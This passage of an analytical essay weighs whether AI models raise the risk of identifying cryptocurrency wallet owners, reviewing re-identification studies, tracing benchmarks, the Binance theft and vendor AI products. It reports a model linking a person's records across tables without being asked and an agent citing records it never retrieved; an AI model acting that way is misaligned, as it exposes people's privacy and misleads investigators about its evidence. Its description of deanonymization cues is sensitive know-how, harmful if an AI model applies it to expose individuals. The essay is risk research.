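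The targets had also published their real identities, and Lermen and colleagues write that the edited profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. Accounts are also much easier to match when people reveal more. When the researchers split each film fan's Reddit posts into two artificial accounts and tried to rejoin them, recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for people who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

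Wen and Li (2026) have since found similar abilities in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and no company controls after release. In *AgentDoxx*, they had a model write 822 invented interviews based on real people's public information, then asked agents to name the people. The five best set-ups identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of them, and two of the five used open-weight models. This strengthens the claim that anyone can use AI models to expose people, although running a large model privately still takes money and some technical skill.

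Wen and Li also found that the agents were much better at recognising the right person than at finding them. Once the person's name appeared in the search results, the agents identified them 91.2% of the time, but even the best set-up retrieved the name for only 53.3% of the interviews. The researchers had chosen people who described themselves publicly online. When they ran a smaller model on 1,250 real, redacted interviews, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. The true number may be higher, since nobody outside Anthropic has an answer key, but 47% is plainly not the risk for an average interviewee.

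These studies targeted people who had written hundreds of comments or answered questions about their work, and none tried to identify the owner of a wallet. A blockchain address comes with no prose, so a model can use these abilities only if somebody has said something about what the address did.

### From a clue to an address

*Pseudonymity at Risk* (Smirnov, Schmid and Victor, 2026) measured how much such remarks reveal on Ethereum. It divides off-chain cues into two kinds. Transaction cues describe a single payment, such as its time, amount, fee or recipient. Account cues describe an address over a longer period, such as its balance, the assets it holds or the day it first became active. Cues are more useful when they are rarer, more exact and more credible. For example, a figure in a company's leaked records is more credible than a boast on social media.

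Their starting anonymity set is every Ethereum account that had ever been active by the end of 2024, which is N = 216,376,711. If k accounts still fit after someone applies a cue, the information gain in bits is

IG = log₂(N/k)

Each bit halves the number of candidates, as in the Railgun measurements. If a cue leaves 100 accounts, N/k is about 2.16 million and the gain is log₂(2,163,767) ≈ 21 bits. This rules out more than 99.9999% of Ethereum accounts, but narrowing the set to one account takes 27.69 bits.

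The averages for single cues vary enormously. The last column below converts each average into the number of accounts it would leave.

| What somebody knows | Average gain in bits | Accounts left, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| The month of a transaction | 5.79 | 3.9 million |
| The day | 9.82 | 240,000 |
| The hour | 13.91 | 14,000 |
| That the payment used a common asset | 8.36 | 660,000 |
| That it used a rare asset | 14.93 | 6,900 |
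| The exact amount | 24.66 | 8 |

If Dana used Ethereum and mentioned paying for something in March, she would be one of millions of possible matches. But a screenshot showing the amount to six decimal places might well match only her account. In 70% of trials, the exact amount alone narrowed the candidates to one account. Round amounts reveal far less because so many people send them.

Weak cues can also add up. If two cues are independent, their gains add, and if they overlap, the second contributes less. Someone who uses one popular dollar-backed token probably uses another, so learning about both gives less information than the two separate gains added together. Knowing the day an account first became active gave 11.20 bits, and knowing one popular token it had used gave 6.32. Together they gave 17.90 bits, slightly more than the sum, narrowing the candidates to around 900 accounts.

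Dates are revealing for the same reason. Smirnov and colleagues excluded very busy accounts and assumed an observer knew some of the days in 2024 when a person sent a transaction. Knowing five days left an average of 84 candidates, and knowing ten left just one in 59.2% of cases. This resembles the finding that a few shopping trips single out a bank card.

Their main example is a disclosure from the bankruptcy of Celsius Network, a cryptocurrency platform. In October 2022, documents from the case made customers' names and transaction histories public, including dates, assets and exact amounts. The blockchain addresses were blacked out, but Reddit users quickly noticed that the remaining details could be used to find those addresses.

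Smirnov and colleagues simulated the leak instead of using the real documents. They took deposits to 11 wallets known to belong to Celsius and counted how many sending addresses matched each combination of details. The day alone identified 0.01% of depositors, the asset alone 0.09%, and the exact amount alone 75%. All three together identified 85.7%.

"Identified" here means that only one address fitted the cues. The researchers did not check who owned it, and if Dana had sent her deposit straight from an exchange, the matching address would belong to the exchange. The study also assumes that each person has one address and that the cues are accurate. But if someone did pay from a personal wallet, the leak could tie their legal name to an entire financial history, and blacking out the address would have done almost nothing to prevent it.

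The researchers needed only ordinary database queries to match the deposits, and anyone with modest technical skills could have run them in 2022. A language model could help someone who doesn't know how to write such queries, but the 85.7% figure measures how revealing the records are and would be the same without AI.

The study used a model only to read social media. Smirnov and colleagues sampled 10,000 Twitter posts about cryptocurrency from 2020 and 2021 and had the model look for cues. It found at least one cue in 23.81% of the posts, and those posts averaged 3.63 cues each. Nearly half the cues were about which assets someone held or moved, and cues of this kind are usually weak. Full addresses and exact balances were much rarer.

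The 24% may be too high. When people labelled 300 of the posts by hand, the model agreed with them 88.33% of the time on whether a post held a cue. But it found every cue they had marked in only 7 of 23 posts. If those 23 were all the posts in which people saw a cue, the hand-labelled rate would be about 8%. However, the researchers found that the human labellers had missed some valid cues. The researchers had not removed posts by bots and scammers, whose claims about their holdings may be invented.

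### How far the two results reach together

Payment records are tables rather than prose, so the case also depends on whether models can match structured data. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* by returning to the Netflix ratings. They gave agents a few of a person's film ratings, with some of the scores and dates altered, and asked which of 1,000 anonymous records belonged to that person.

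With two ratings, OpenAI's GPT-5 found the right record 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% to 60.2% for the older method. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 found it 53.3% of the time, and its results varied widely between samples. With eight ratings, every method found the right record at least 97% of the time.

When the data were rich, the models were barely more accurate than a program from 2008. Their advantage was that they worked from instructions in plain language, whereas somebody had to design and tune the program. This is the kind of saving one would expect if AI models make exposure cheap, though an expert wrote the instructions and chose the data.

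Ko and colleagues also found that models sometimes identify people without being asked. They invented pairs of small tables, some describing customers' purchases, in which exactly one person appeared in both. For one type of table, Claude 4.5 linked that person's records in 16 of 20 cases when the user had asked only an ordinary question about the data. Each table had ten rows, so the task was much easier than searching a blockchain. The result still suggests that an employee might expose a customer without meaning to.

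It is reasonable to infer from the work of Lermen, Smirnov and their colleagues that people who publish exact details of their payments under an account that also reveals who they are have lost much of the protection that obscurity gave them. A model can read their posts for a few dollars, and the details can be enough to single out an address. This conclusion is fairly robust because it doesn't depend on models being better than human investigators.

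The studies do not establish that an ordinary person would name more wallet owners with a model than without one, because neither had people attempt identifications both ways.

Multiplying 67% by 85.7% also wouldn't give a sound estimate of the combined risk. The first figure applies to forum users who had publicly linked their real identities, and the second to depositors whose exact records were available. Most wallet owners belong to neither group, and a mistake about either the account or the address would link the money to the wrong person.

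Press coverage has sometimes overlooked this gap. Protos' *AI agents want to identify your crypto wallet using social media* calls the implications of Lermen and colleagues' work for cryptocurrency "obvious", though it acknowledges that the researchers did not focus on wallets. Those implications are plausible, but no published study appears to have tested whether a language model can identify wallet owners.

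The work with the most similar aim is *Invisible Trails?* (2026), which describes a prototype for police that links cryptocurrency addresses to social media accounts through online tracking. In its test cases, the system matched a suspect's address to an account on the Chinese platform Weibo. The method depends on web-tracking data rather than a model's reading of public posts, so it provides little evidence of what an ordinary person could do with a chatbot.

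Recent blockchain tests have instead required language models to follow money. The benchmark from Fu and colleagues and *ABF-Bench* (2026) both use stolen funds, and *ABF-Bench* limits how much data each agent can look up. Every agent in *ABF-Bench* stopped searching too early, and a simple program that followed all the branches in turn found more of the trail than any of them.

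## The case that data and specialist tools set the limit

Dana's name is not on the ledger, so even a skilled investigator can't find it there. This is why some people expect general models to add little. A model can reason about records that its user can open, but it doesn't give the user subpoena power or a subscription to a tracing company's database.

The material a searcher can reach limits what reasoning can achieve. Let *a* be the share of targets whose names appear in that material, and *s* the share of those targets the searcher identifies. Overall recall is *a* × *s*, which can't exceed *a*. Suppose a stranger can reach the right material for 10% of wallet owners and identifies 30% of them on his own. His recall is 3%, and a perfect model could raise it only to 10%.

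Someone who thinks AI makes exposure easy could accept this formula but argue that *a* is large because people publish so much about themselves. They could also point out that an increase from 3% to 10% more than triples the number of people exposed. A low ceiling limits the total harm, but a model can still account for most of that harm.

### Where the names are kept

Exchanges hold many of the most useful records. Police can compel an exchange to hand them over, as they did in the Gratkowski case, but Dana's former partner can't. Leaks like the Celsius disclosure occasionally make such records public. Governments can also buy data. The law and policy site Just Security describes US agencies buying detailed records of people's movements, communications and associations from commercial brokers. Limited access to data does little to restrain a searcher who already holds such records, and a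 model may save that searcher a great deal of work.

A tracing company's private database of named addresses is harder to copy than its software. Staff build it over years by dealing with businesses and asking them to confirm addresses. Some of that work can't be repeated. For example, nobody can make a test purchase from Hansa Market to learn which addresses it used, because the market has shut down. Even the market leader's coverage was patchy when researchers checked it against seized records, and someone without a subscription starts with much less.

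However, the labels usually describe companies or functions, not private individuals. *Building a Harness That Lets an LLM Explore the Blockchain* describes how the security company Blockaid keeps attribution labels alongside data from more than 30 blockchains. Its examples include a verified contract and a deposit address belonging to a service that moves assets between blockchains. A subscription would therefore help Dana's former partner much less than it helps police, who can follow up a label with a subpoena.

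AI may also make labels easier to produce. Blockaid's agents label the addresses they investigate, and Blockaid can use those labels in later investigations. This could help a database show what more addresses do, but it wouldn't reveal who owns a personal wallet.

### Counting only the added harm

Even when the data are open, a model may do only what older tools already could. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) developed this point into a framework for assessing the "marginal risk" of open-weight models. They defined marginal risk as the extent to which these models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or existing technology such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) traces the recommendation to assess marginal risk to an earlier policy brief. Uplift is the same kind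 of difference, measured between a person's performance with a model and their performance with existing tools alone.

The framework has six steps. In Dana's case, an analyst would first specify the threat, such as a former partner with no training who wants to see her spending. The analyst would then establish what he could do without the model, and which defences already hinder him, such as the exchange's refusal to release customer files. Next, the analyst would look for evidence that the model adds to the risk, and consider how easily new defences could counter the added risk. Finally, the analyst would state any assumptions and uncertainties.

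Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. In one of their examples, a model duplicates an existing risk by giving out biological information already available on Wikipedia. Free websites that label addresses reduce a model's marginal risk in the same way.

But the framework doesn't always support the sceptics' case. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of faked sexual images to be considerable, even though people had long been able to make them in Photoshop. One reason was that the new models made this much easier for non-experts. Likewise, the existence of tracing software does not show that a model adds nothing for someone who couldn't use that software.

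The choice of baseline also matters, because if an evaluator compares each new model only with the one before it, every increase may look small while the total becomes large. Kapoor and colleagues allow for several baselines and expect marginal risk to change as models and defences improve. They also warn that their framework does not weigh risks against benefits, so it isn't enough to decide whether a company should release a model.

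Kapoor and colleagues examined seven kinds of misuse, none of which was deanonymization, but Wen and Li cite them in their study of re-identification. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration took a marginal-risk approach in its report on open models and listed privacy among the possible harms. flyingpenguin's blog post *AI Security Researchers Getting Better at Crying Wolf About Privacy* makes the argument more bluntly, dismissing the exposure of careless pseudonymous posters as "not news". It may not be news that such exposure is possible, but Lermen and colleagues were mainly concerned with its cost.

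Nobody appears to have published a full marginal-risk analysis of financial deanonymization. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools. The marginal-risk argument therefore explains what evaluators should measure, but it gives no reason to assume that the marginal risk will be small.

### How agents compare with ordinary programs

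*CryptoBench* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested general models on questions that cryptocurrency professionals wrote to resemble their own work. It has 50 questions a month. Some require facts, such as trading volume or whether a data service labels an address as an influencer's. Others require predictions, such as how often an address will trade over the coming week. A language model marks each answer from 0 to 3, and a score is the share of available marks that the tested model earned.

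Between 12 October and 11 November 2025, Grok-4, used through its own web interface, came first of ten models with 44.0%. GPT-5 came second with 30.0%. It earned 58.8% on simple retrieval but less than 7% on prediction. None of the models had privileged access to proprietary data, and nearly all struggled with the on-chain intelligence category, which is the closest to tracing.

Guo and colleagues conclude that models can retrieve facts but often fail to reason from them. In one case, an agent found the correct returns for two currencies but failed to identify which had performed better. That is plainly a reasoning failure, but failing to predict next week's trades is less clearly one, since a competent analyst might fail too. Judging from the reported percentages, there were also only 16 prediction questions, on which GPT-5 earned three of 48 marks. The models are now more than a year old,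 so these scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do.

Comparing an agent with a program that follows fixed rules tests the sceptics' case more directly. Yu and Knottenbelt (2026) did this in *LOCARD* for funds that move between blockchains. They collected 151,461 records from 2025 on THORChain, a service that swaps coins on one blockchain for coins on another. THORChain's official records show both sides of each swap, so the researchers knew the right answers.

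Their agent ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The researchers gave it the payment on the receiving side of a swap and asked it to find the payment that had funded it. They tested it on 1,200 large, fast swaps, divided equally among 12 currency pairs. The agent found the right payment in 94% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair. A script following the same rules did equally well or slightly better for every pair.

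The agent was counted as finding the right payment if that payment was among the candidates, and there could be many. Its first choice was right in 4% of swaps from Ethereum to Bitcoin and 62% of swaps from Dogecoin to Ethereum. Each trace cost about $0.20 and took one to two minutes. Yu and Knottenbelt acknowledge that they showed an agent could follow the rules faithfully, not that it could outperform a script.

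The researchers also tried the agent on the theft from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. They gave it five Bitcoin payments from the laundering, and it traced all of them to one Ethereum address. This suggests an agent can combine several trails, but it is a single case that they selected and labelled themselves.

*ABF-Bench*, which the same two researchers published with a colleague in October 2026, tested newer models on 31 tasks from the Bybit theft. A simple branch-by-branch program recovered 88% of the fund movements. GPT-5.5 recovered 75% in software designed for tracing, but only 47% in Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent. Claude Opus 4.8 recovered 10% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It would have scored 54% if the researchers had counted movements it supported by citing records it had never retrieved.

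A program can raise its recall by following everything. The simple program's precision was 78%, compared with 92% for the specialised agent. Combining average precision and recall gives both an F1 of about 0.83. The simple program lost precision mainly by following real but irrelevant movements beyond the boundaries of the task, and a human investigator would have to sort these out.

The specialised agent was also much better at recognising exchanges and similar services that the task had not labelled. Where it could have continued, it stopped at 89% of these services, while the simple program stopped at none. This partly makes up for a missing private label, because the investigator learns that a company probably holds the funds, though not which one.

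*CryptoFlowBench* (He, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) used public reports on 22 incidents to test whether software could reconstruct the path of the money over several steps. An agent running on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, did clearly better than conventional methods, with an F1 of 0.734 compared with 0.432 for the best of them. The test had only 51 paths, so the exact margin is uncertain.

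In a related task, a random forest outscored the agent by 0.588 to 0.306 when both were given the starting point. When they had to find the starting point themselves, the agent outscored the random forest by 0.375 to 0.309. Giving the agent specialist detection tools lowered its score on paths from 0.734 to 0.628. He et al. suggest that the tools' scores may have led it to choose steps that looked plausible individually but didn't fit the whole trail.

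In the newest results, from November 2026, Fu and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra recovered an average of about 60% of the relevant transfers across their 24 incidents, but less than 2% in each of the three largest. In those three, it stopped after seeing less than 2.5% of the relevant transfers. On the Bybit case, it reported about 52% of the relevant transfers it had seen, while each of three GPT-5.6 models reported less than 5% of those it had seen. Newer models may be getting better at keeping track of evidence, but they still miss most of the relevant transfers in very large cases.

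### The software around the model

*Tracing the Shadows* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) provides the strongest evidence that specialist software is important. The paper's program, AMLGuard, follows stolen funds through complicated transactions. One ordinary exchange of tokens can trigger dozens of transfers between contracts, and the program has to work out from these what the person was doing.

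AMLGuard's fixed rules settled 77.1% of the transactions in the researchers' dataset. It passes the rest to a language model, along with similar examples that people have labelled. It then checks the model's answer against the recorded transfers and has the model revise it if the two conflict.

Wu and colleagues tested this part of the system by having it classify what each of 200 transactions did, for example whether it was a swap or a deposit. The transactions came from services that were not among the labelled examples.

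| Model | Model alone | Without the checks | Without the examples | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 83.5% | 86.5% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.5% | 87.0% | 83.5% | 96.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.0% | 88.5% | 85.5% | 97.5% |

The surrounding software added 25 to 30.5 percentage points, while the choice of model changed the final score by at most one point. The full system cost about $0.007 per transaction. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, and a late-2026 model might depend less on that software.

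Blockaid similarly reports spending most of its time on the software that makes the model's reasoning repeatable and trustworthy. However, it sells such software, so it has an interest in emphasising this.

The model still improved AMLGuard's results. When Wu and colleagues relied on the rules alone, the share of laundering addresses found fell from 98.4% to 94.8% in cases confined to one blockchain, and from 95.8% to 82.5% in cases that crossed blockchains. Existing software can therefore find almost as many addresses without a model in simpler cases, but a model adds more when the trail is complicated.

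AMLGuard is also evidence against the view that specialist tools will keep limiting what ordinary people can do. The program is just over 3,000 lines of Python, and a prototype is online. Coding agents now regularly write much longer programs. A person with a capable agent might therefore be able to download this kind of software or have the agent write it, without needing a specialist to build it.

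That possibility is untested, and the code is only part of the system. AMLGuard also uses 1,787 labelled transactions, which the researchers checked by hand. An agent might produce similar examples, but a novice would have trouble noticing if they were wrong. The *ABF-Bench* results suggest that software design also matters, since the same model recovered 75% of movements with one set of software and 47% with another. Software is still a weaker barrier than it was, but a better program doesn't give its user access to an exchange's customer files.

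### Following the money without learning the name

None of these tests asked a model to identify a wallet's owner. The correct answers were market facts and forecasts, types of transaction, or addresses and the transfers between them. *ABF-Bench* explicitly excludes real-world attribution from its task. AMLGuard stops when funds reach an exchange, which an investigator would have to ask for identity records. It also stops at mixers, which received some of the funds in 66 of its 82 cases.

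A model can occasionally supply a name from memory. *ABF-Bench* gave its agents text that did not name Bybit or Lazarus, the North Korean group blamed for the theft from Bybit, but Claude Code still named the incident in 21 of the 31 transcripts that the researchers examined. The case was famous, however, and the FBI had published a notice about it. A model is much less likely to have learned who owns an ordinary person's wallet.

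Being better at tracing funds would help Dana's former partner very little, because her coins can be traced in a few steps to an exchange that won't tell him whose they were. A model that misses more than 98% of the transfers in the Bybit theft might still help him match a payment to something she has posted, so its poor tracing score should not reassure her.

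## The case for giving investigators the strongest tools

Police and tracing companies usually deal with a different kind of case from Dana's. Someone has stolen money, the victim wants it back, and the thief is still moving it. Those who want investigators to have the strongest AI argue that criminals can move money across several blockchains within minutes, that few people know how to follow them, and that any delay hurts victims.

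Raymond Chan, who leads anti-money-laundering work at the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the city's banking regulator, made a version of this argument in a speech on 17 November 2026. He said that illicit funds are hard to intercept and recover because digital assets move quickly and across borders, and their owners use pseudonyms. Zhitong Finance (2026) reported that the HKMA is studying AI agents as a response.

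Chan also sees crypto as having an advantage over cash for investigators, because its transactions "leave a permanent public trail on the blockchain" (quoted in Torpey, 2026, *AI Cops Are Now Tracking Crypto Transactions Through the Dystopian Blockchain Panopticon*). Chan invited the audience to imagine one agent that combined this trail with banks' customer checks, intelligence about scams and the power to freeze funds rapidly. The agent is only an idea so far, but it would have the customer files that a general model lacks.

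Hong Kong's banks have adopted simpler AI quickly. Chan (2024), in *Opening remarks at Experience Sharing Forum on Use of Artificial Intelligence*, asked them how effectively they were using it against money laundering, "if at all". A year later, according to the law firm Timothy Loh, the HKMA reported that 48 institutions had studied AI for monitoring transactions, that over 30% had adopted it, and that it expected adoption to exceed 80% within one to two years. By June 2026, banks with significant operations in the city had sent their plans to the HKMA (2026), which was running a workshop on agents. Banks and their regulator evidently believe in the technology, but these figures don't measure how much laundering it has stopped.

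American officials stress the shortage of people. James Barnacle, who runs the FBI's New York office, told Fortune (2026) that the bureau had gone from a handful of cryptocurrency cases in 2015 to thousands. Koopman, a senior tax investigator, said in the same article that the Internal Revenue Service had kept pace "because of the companies that existed, like TRM". Blockworks' *99% of law enforcement needs more crypto-focused training* describes a 2023 TRM Labs survey in which over half of respondents named too few investigators, too little expertise and too little funding as the main obstacles. More recently, TRM complained in a news story that MEXC republished that "the caseload is growing faster than the workforce".

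TRM profits when police agree with it. Roberts (2026) reports in *TRM Labs valuation doubles to $2 billion* that the company expects annual recurring revenue of $100 million this year. But the FBI, which isn't selling anything, describes the workload similarly.

A heavy caseload doesn't show that AI is the remedy, because some delays have other causes. TRM Labs' *TRM Launches Free Deconfliction Platform for Law Enforcement* describes four agencies that had been working separately on cases involving the same criminal group. A shared register of who is investigating what can fix that without a language model.

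Supporters also point out that criminals already have AI. Redbord, TRM's head of policy, told a US House committee that a single agent can now do work that once needed a team, such as translating messages and writing phishing emails. Redbord expects open models on home computers to let more people do this. If that is right, denying investigators strong models would slow them down without slowing the criminals. The same trend would also make tracing help available to people no vendor would accept as customers.

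### The first hour of the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance, the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) attributes the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean group, and describes the attacker as "in a race against the clock". Some of the stolen funds were in bitcoin and ether, which nobody can freeze. Billions more were in stablecoins, dollar-tracking tokens that the issuing company can block in any wallet.

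The attacker therefore moved $500 million of stablecoins into a wallet for swapping them. Over nearly 20 minutes, the attacker swapped $325 million of them for $285 million of ether, giving up $40 million, or 12%, to hold an asset that no issuer could freeze. On average, the attacker converted about $16 million of freezable money every minute.

Chainalysis timed the first freezes at 54 minutes after the money began to leave. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), which draws on TRM's figures, reports that the issuer Tether froze $971.1 million and its rival Circle froze $823 million three minutes later. The attacker still held about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether.

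This is the best evidence for the view that minutes matter. Another ten minutes of swapping at the same pace would have put about $160 million more out of reach. However, the issuers could act without knowing who the thief was, because they control their tokens and the stolen money had come straight from Binance's own wallets. Even perfect tracing would not have let anyone freeze the $2.4 billion.

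Chainalysis's investigators traced the money with the company's new AI product, Chain. The attacker had moved it through tens of thousands of addresses on nearly a dozen blockchains, repeatedly switching blockchains through bridges, which are services that transfer assets between them. A payment into a bridge is recorded on one blockchain and the matching payment out on another. The investigators asked Chain to find the matches instead of searching each blockchain by hand. Torpey reports that one investigator said the team no longer needed custom scripts or outside data services.

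That remark also shows that the baseline was experts who could already write scripts, so they mainly gained time. On a similar matching problem, Yu and Knottenbelt's script did at least as well as their agent. Even if Chain found nothing that a good script would have missed, it may have been very useful to a team that didn't have time to write one.

Most of the assets were frozen within a day. By the following afternoon, Binance counted about $3 billion frozen by several partners, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Says Partners Froze About $3 Billion in Stolen Assets After Hack* (2026). On 12 November, Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *US authorities freeze billions in stolen Binance crypto* that federal authorities had frozen more than $2.7 billion. Ten days later, Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) reported $2.85 billion frozen and another $2.35 billion still in wallets linked to the attack.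 Binance had not confirmed how much it had recovered.

These totals count different things, so the small changes between them mean little. But there is no sign in them that three weeks of further tracing led to much more freezing. The tracing may still help if the attacker tries to cash out at an exchange, or if a case reaches court. For now, the obstacle to freezing the money is its location. Radar Digital also reports that Elliptic, another tracing company, followed $149 million in bitcoin into CoinJoins, the joint payments on which the shared-input rule fails. The FBI has had to urge the people who run the swap service THORChain to block transactions tied to the theft.

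### When speed matters less

Investigators can have much longer to catch a thief than to freeze the stolen money. Marrinan (2025), in *Blockchain*, describes the 2016 theft of 120,000 bitcoins, then worth $72 million, from an exchange. Six years later, US authorities arrested two people and seized bitcoins by then worth billions of dollars. Marrinan, a consultant who favours tracing, concludes that time is all a good investigator needs.

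The two halves of the argument therefore support different tools. Urgency is a reason to help investigators follow funds and reach whoever can freeze them, neither of which requires a suspect's name. The name matters for an arrest, but the ledger will still be available after a court has had time to consider a subpoena. Kidnapping and extortion are exceptions because identifying a suspect quickly may protect someone still in danger.

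Marrinan's other evidence is less helpful for judging what an ordinary victim can expect, because it shows what a huge investigation can achieve. He reports that authorities seized more than $22 billion within a few months of 2025, but about $15 billion of that came from a single case against the head of a Cambodian conglomerate.

Ordinary victims may have the most to gain from cheap tracing. Marrinan cites 149,686 complaints of cryptocurrency fraud to the FBI in 2024, with losses totaling $9.3 billion, an average of about $62,000 per complaint. Few police forces can spare a specialist for weeks to pursue a loss of that size, especially if the money has probably gone abroad. The same low price of $4 an attempt that makes it worthwhile for a scammer to target Dana would also make it worthwhile for a detective to investigate if somebody robbed her.

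### What the companies sell

The products that appeared in 2026 let an investigator ask for an analysis in ordinary language. PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Launches AI Agents for Crypto Crime Investigations* explains that this is appealing because blockchain data are public but hard to interpret, and few people have the training to do it.

TRM Labs (2026) launched its Co-Case Agent on 25 March, inside the tracing program it already sold to police, cryptocurrency businesses and others. The agent follows funds, checks an investigator's chart for mistakes and suggests next steps. TRM Labs' *March Product Highlights* adds that the agent "does not automate decisions" and that the software logs every output. A log lets a supervisor or defence lawyer see how the agent reached a result, which is valuable when the result is wrong, but it doesn't measure how often the agent is wrong.

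TRM Labs' *Trace and Act on Crypto Linked to Crime* goes further and promises that every action will stay "human-led and court-defensible". That is a sales claim, and courts decide case by case what is defensible. *Crypto tracing is revolutionizing crime-fighting, but critics call it a 'junk science'* (Schwartz, 2024) shows that the reliability of tracing evidence was already in dispute before AI agents arrived.

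Ardence, which TRM Labs launched on 13 October, covers more than blockchains and includes intelligence from more than 60 partners. TRM built it for government investigators, cyber threat analysts and companies' compliance teams, whose cases include fraud, child exploitation and terrorism financing. In a cryptocurrency case, the owner's name has to come from outside the ledger, so a product that adds outside data could improve attribution more than one that only improves tracing.

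In November, TRM added a service called Beacon Concierge. It helps verified police agencies trace stolen funds, prepare evidence and send urgent freeze requests to the right platforms, according to *TRM Labs Builds Rapid Response Layer for Stolen Crypto* (Jones, 2026). A small force with no specialist would need this help in the first hour after a theft.

Chainalysis announced in the spring that its agents would be available from the summer. Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Launches Blockchain Intelligence Agents* (2026) predicted that they would let customers do far more work without a matching increase in staff. Chainalysis then released Chain in a limited preview on 19 November. It gives agents access to all the company's blockchain data in one workspace and can produce charts and reports or turn an investigator's own method into an automated routine.

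Chainalysis says on Chain's product page, which Torpey quotes, that it has mapped more than 450 billion transactions and identified more than 180,000 entities. An entity such as an exchange can control millions of addresses, so the entity count can't be used to work out what share of addresses have labels. But the count is far too small to include most private owners, since more than 216 million Ethereum accounts alone had been active by the end of 2024.

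Other companies have made similar moves. In September, Elliptic released Decode, an agent that answers questions about the risk of blockchain activity, and the company now advertises compliance "at agentic speed" (Elliptic, 2026). Crystal Intelligence previewed an AI investigator the day before Chain appeared. AMLBot launched its AI Tracer in July and sells it to people without specialist knowledge, which brings this kind of product closer to the untrained users who are central to the uplift question.

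If these products work as their makers describe, an officer with little training can start an investigation that used to need a specialist. That would be uplift in skill as well as speed. But the officer also has to notice when the answer is wrong, which a fluent report may make harder. Marot, speaking for Chainalysis in PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Puts AI on the Crypto Crime Beat*, warns that a language model added to an existing product can be "fancy, but not necessarily reliable".

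Chan has told banks that they will bear the blame for such errors. At the Asian Financial Forum, Chan said the HKMA would never accept the excuse that a machine had caused a problem with a bank's controls, according to The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026). That rule is sensible, but it means trained people still have to check the agents' work, and the banks and police are short of trained people.

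### From 45 minutes to 5

Brian Higdon of the payments company MoonPay makes the most specific claim about Chain. In a testimonial on the product page, he says it "turned a 45-minute manual investigation into a 5-minute automated task". Chainalysis made a bolder claim in its launch message, saying that work that took days now takes minutes.

Higdon's statement cannot be used to measure uplift, though it may be true. It describes one company's experience with one kind of investigation. A ninefold saving on routine work would still be worth paying for.

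One problem is that nobody else did the same work without Chain. An analyst who has already investigated a case by hand knows what to look for and would be faster the second time with any tool. Another analyst might have needed 20 minutes, or might have had a script that did the job in two minutes. To address this, an evaluator would give similar cases to two groups of analysts and randomly choose which group gets the agent.

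The testimonial also gives no accuracy score. A fast answer that somebody has to check or redo is less of a saving than it looks. Suppose an analyst spends *r* minutes checking each result and has to redo a share *e* of the cases by hand. The average time per case is then 5 + *r* + 45*e* minutes. The following figures for checking and redoing are invented:

| Minutes spent checking | Share of cases redone | Average minutes per case | Gain over 45 minutes |
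|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5 | 9 times faster |
| 10 | 0% | 15 | 3 times faster |
| 10 | 20% | 24 | 1.9 times faster |
| 20 | 40% | 43 | Almost none |

Even this calculation is generous, because it assumes that the analyst catches every mistake. A missed error would make the product look faster, since nobody spends time correcting it, but an innocent customer might lose access to an account. The five minutes may also leave out the time spent building and testing the automated routine. If that took a day, MoonPay would need to run the routine about a dozen times before it saved any time.

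Finally, Chainalysis chose which testimonial to publish, and a seller would naturally choose one that reports a large gain. Suppose Chain cuts one type of case from 45 minutes to 5, but nine other equally common types still take 45. The average would fall only to 41 minutes, but a customer could still truthfully report a ninefold gain.

Independent researchers have tested some of the data behind Chainalysis's products, but not Chain itself. Lubbertsen and colleagues found that the labels for BestMixer missed three quarters of the mixer's addresses. An agent that relied on labels this incomplete might finish in five minutes instead of 45 but wrongly report that funds were clean.

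### Connecting a general model to a private database

Customers can connect their own AI tools, including Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, to Chain. TRM lists a product for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI models to outside data and software. So does Iknaio, a smaller company that sells to professionals and authorities and wants to put tracing "at everyone's desk" (*Investigate crypto money flows*). Vendors are also connecting their products to each other. Unit21, for example, has combined TRM's data with its own AI agents, which investigate fraud alerts for banks and other companies.

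These connections make general models and specialist tools less distinct. Until recently, a specialist tool was a program with its own interface and training courses, and customers paid partly for the ability to use it. A general model can now replace much of that interface and training, but customers still need the vendor's private database, and the vendor still decides who may search it.

What the same model can do therefore depends heavily on which data its user can access. Dana's former partner can use it to search the web and the public ledger. A compliance officer at an exchange may be able to use it to query a tracing company's labels and the exchange's own customer files in one conversation. An evaluator will underestimate what the officer can do if the test leaves out the tracing company's database, and overestimate what the former partner can do if the test includes it. Comparing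 the results of both tests would show how much the database contributes, but the company that sells it would have to allow the test.

The barrier also depends on the vendor's security. The day after the Binance theft, Chainalysis (2026) disclosed that an intruder had got into its systems. According to EconoTimes' *Chainalysis Says Intruder Used Agentic Methods to Access Customer Data* (2026), the company said the intruder had used agentic techniques and had reached records containing users' names, email addresses and roles. Its review had so far found no evidence that the intruder had reached investigation data or credentials. If the labels had leaked, anyone with a copy could have connected a general model to them without a licence or a vendor watching the searches.

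## Does a model help an unskilled person more than existing tools do?

Dana's former partner can already search the web and look up addresses on a free blockchain viewer, a website that displays the public ledger. To learn whether a model would help him more than these tools do, an evaluator has to compare people like him working with and without one. The most reliable way is a randomised trial, in which researchers assign people to groups by chance so that the groups should differ on average only in the tools they get.

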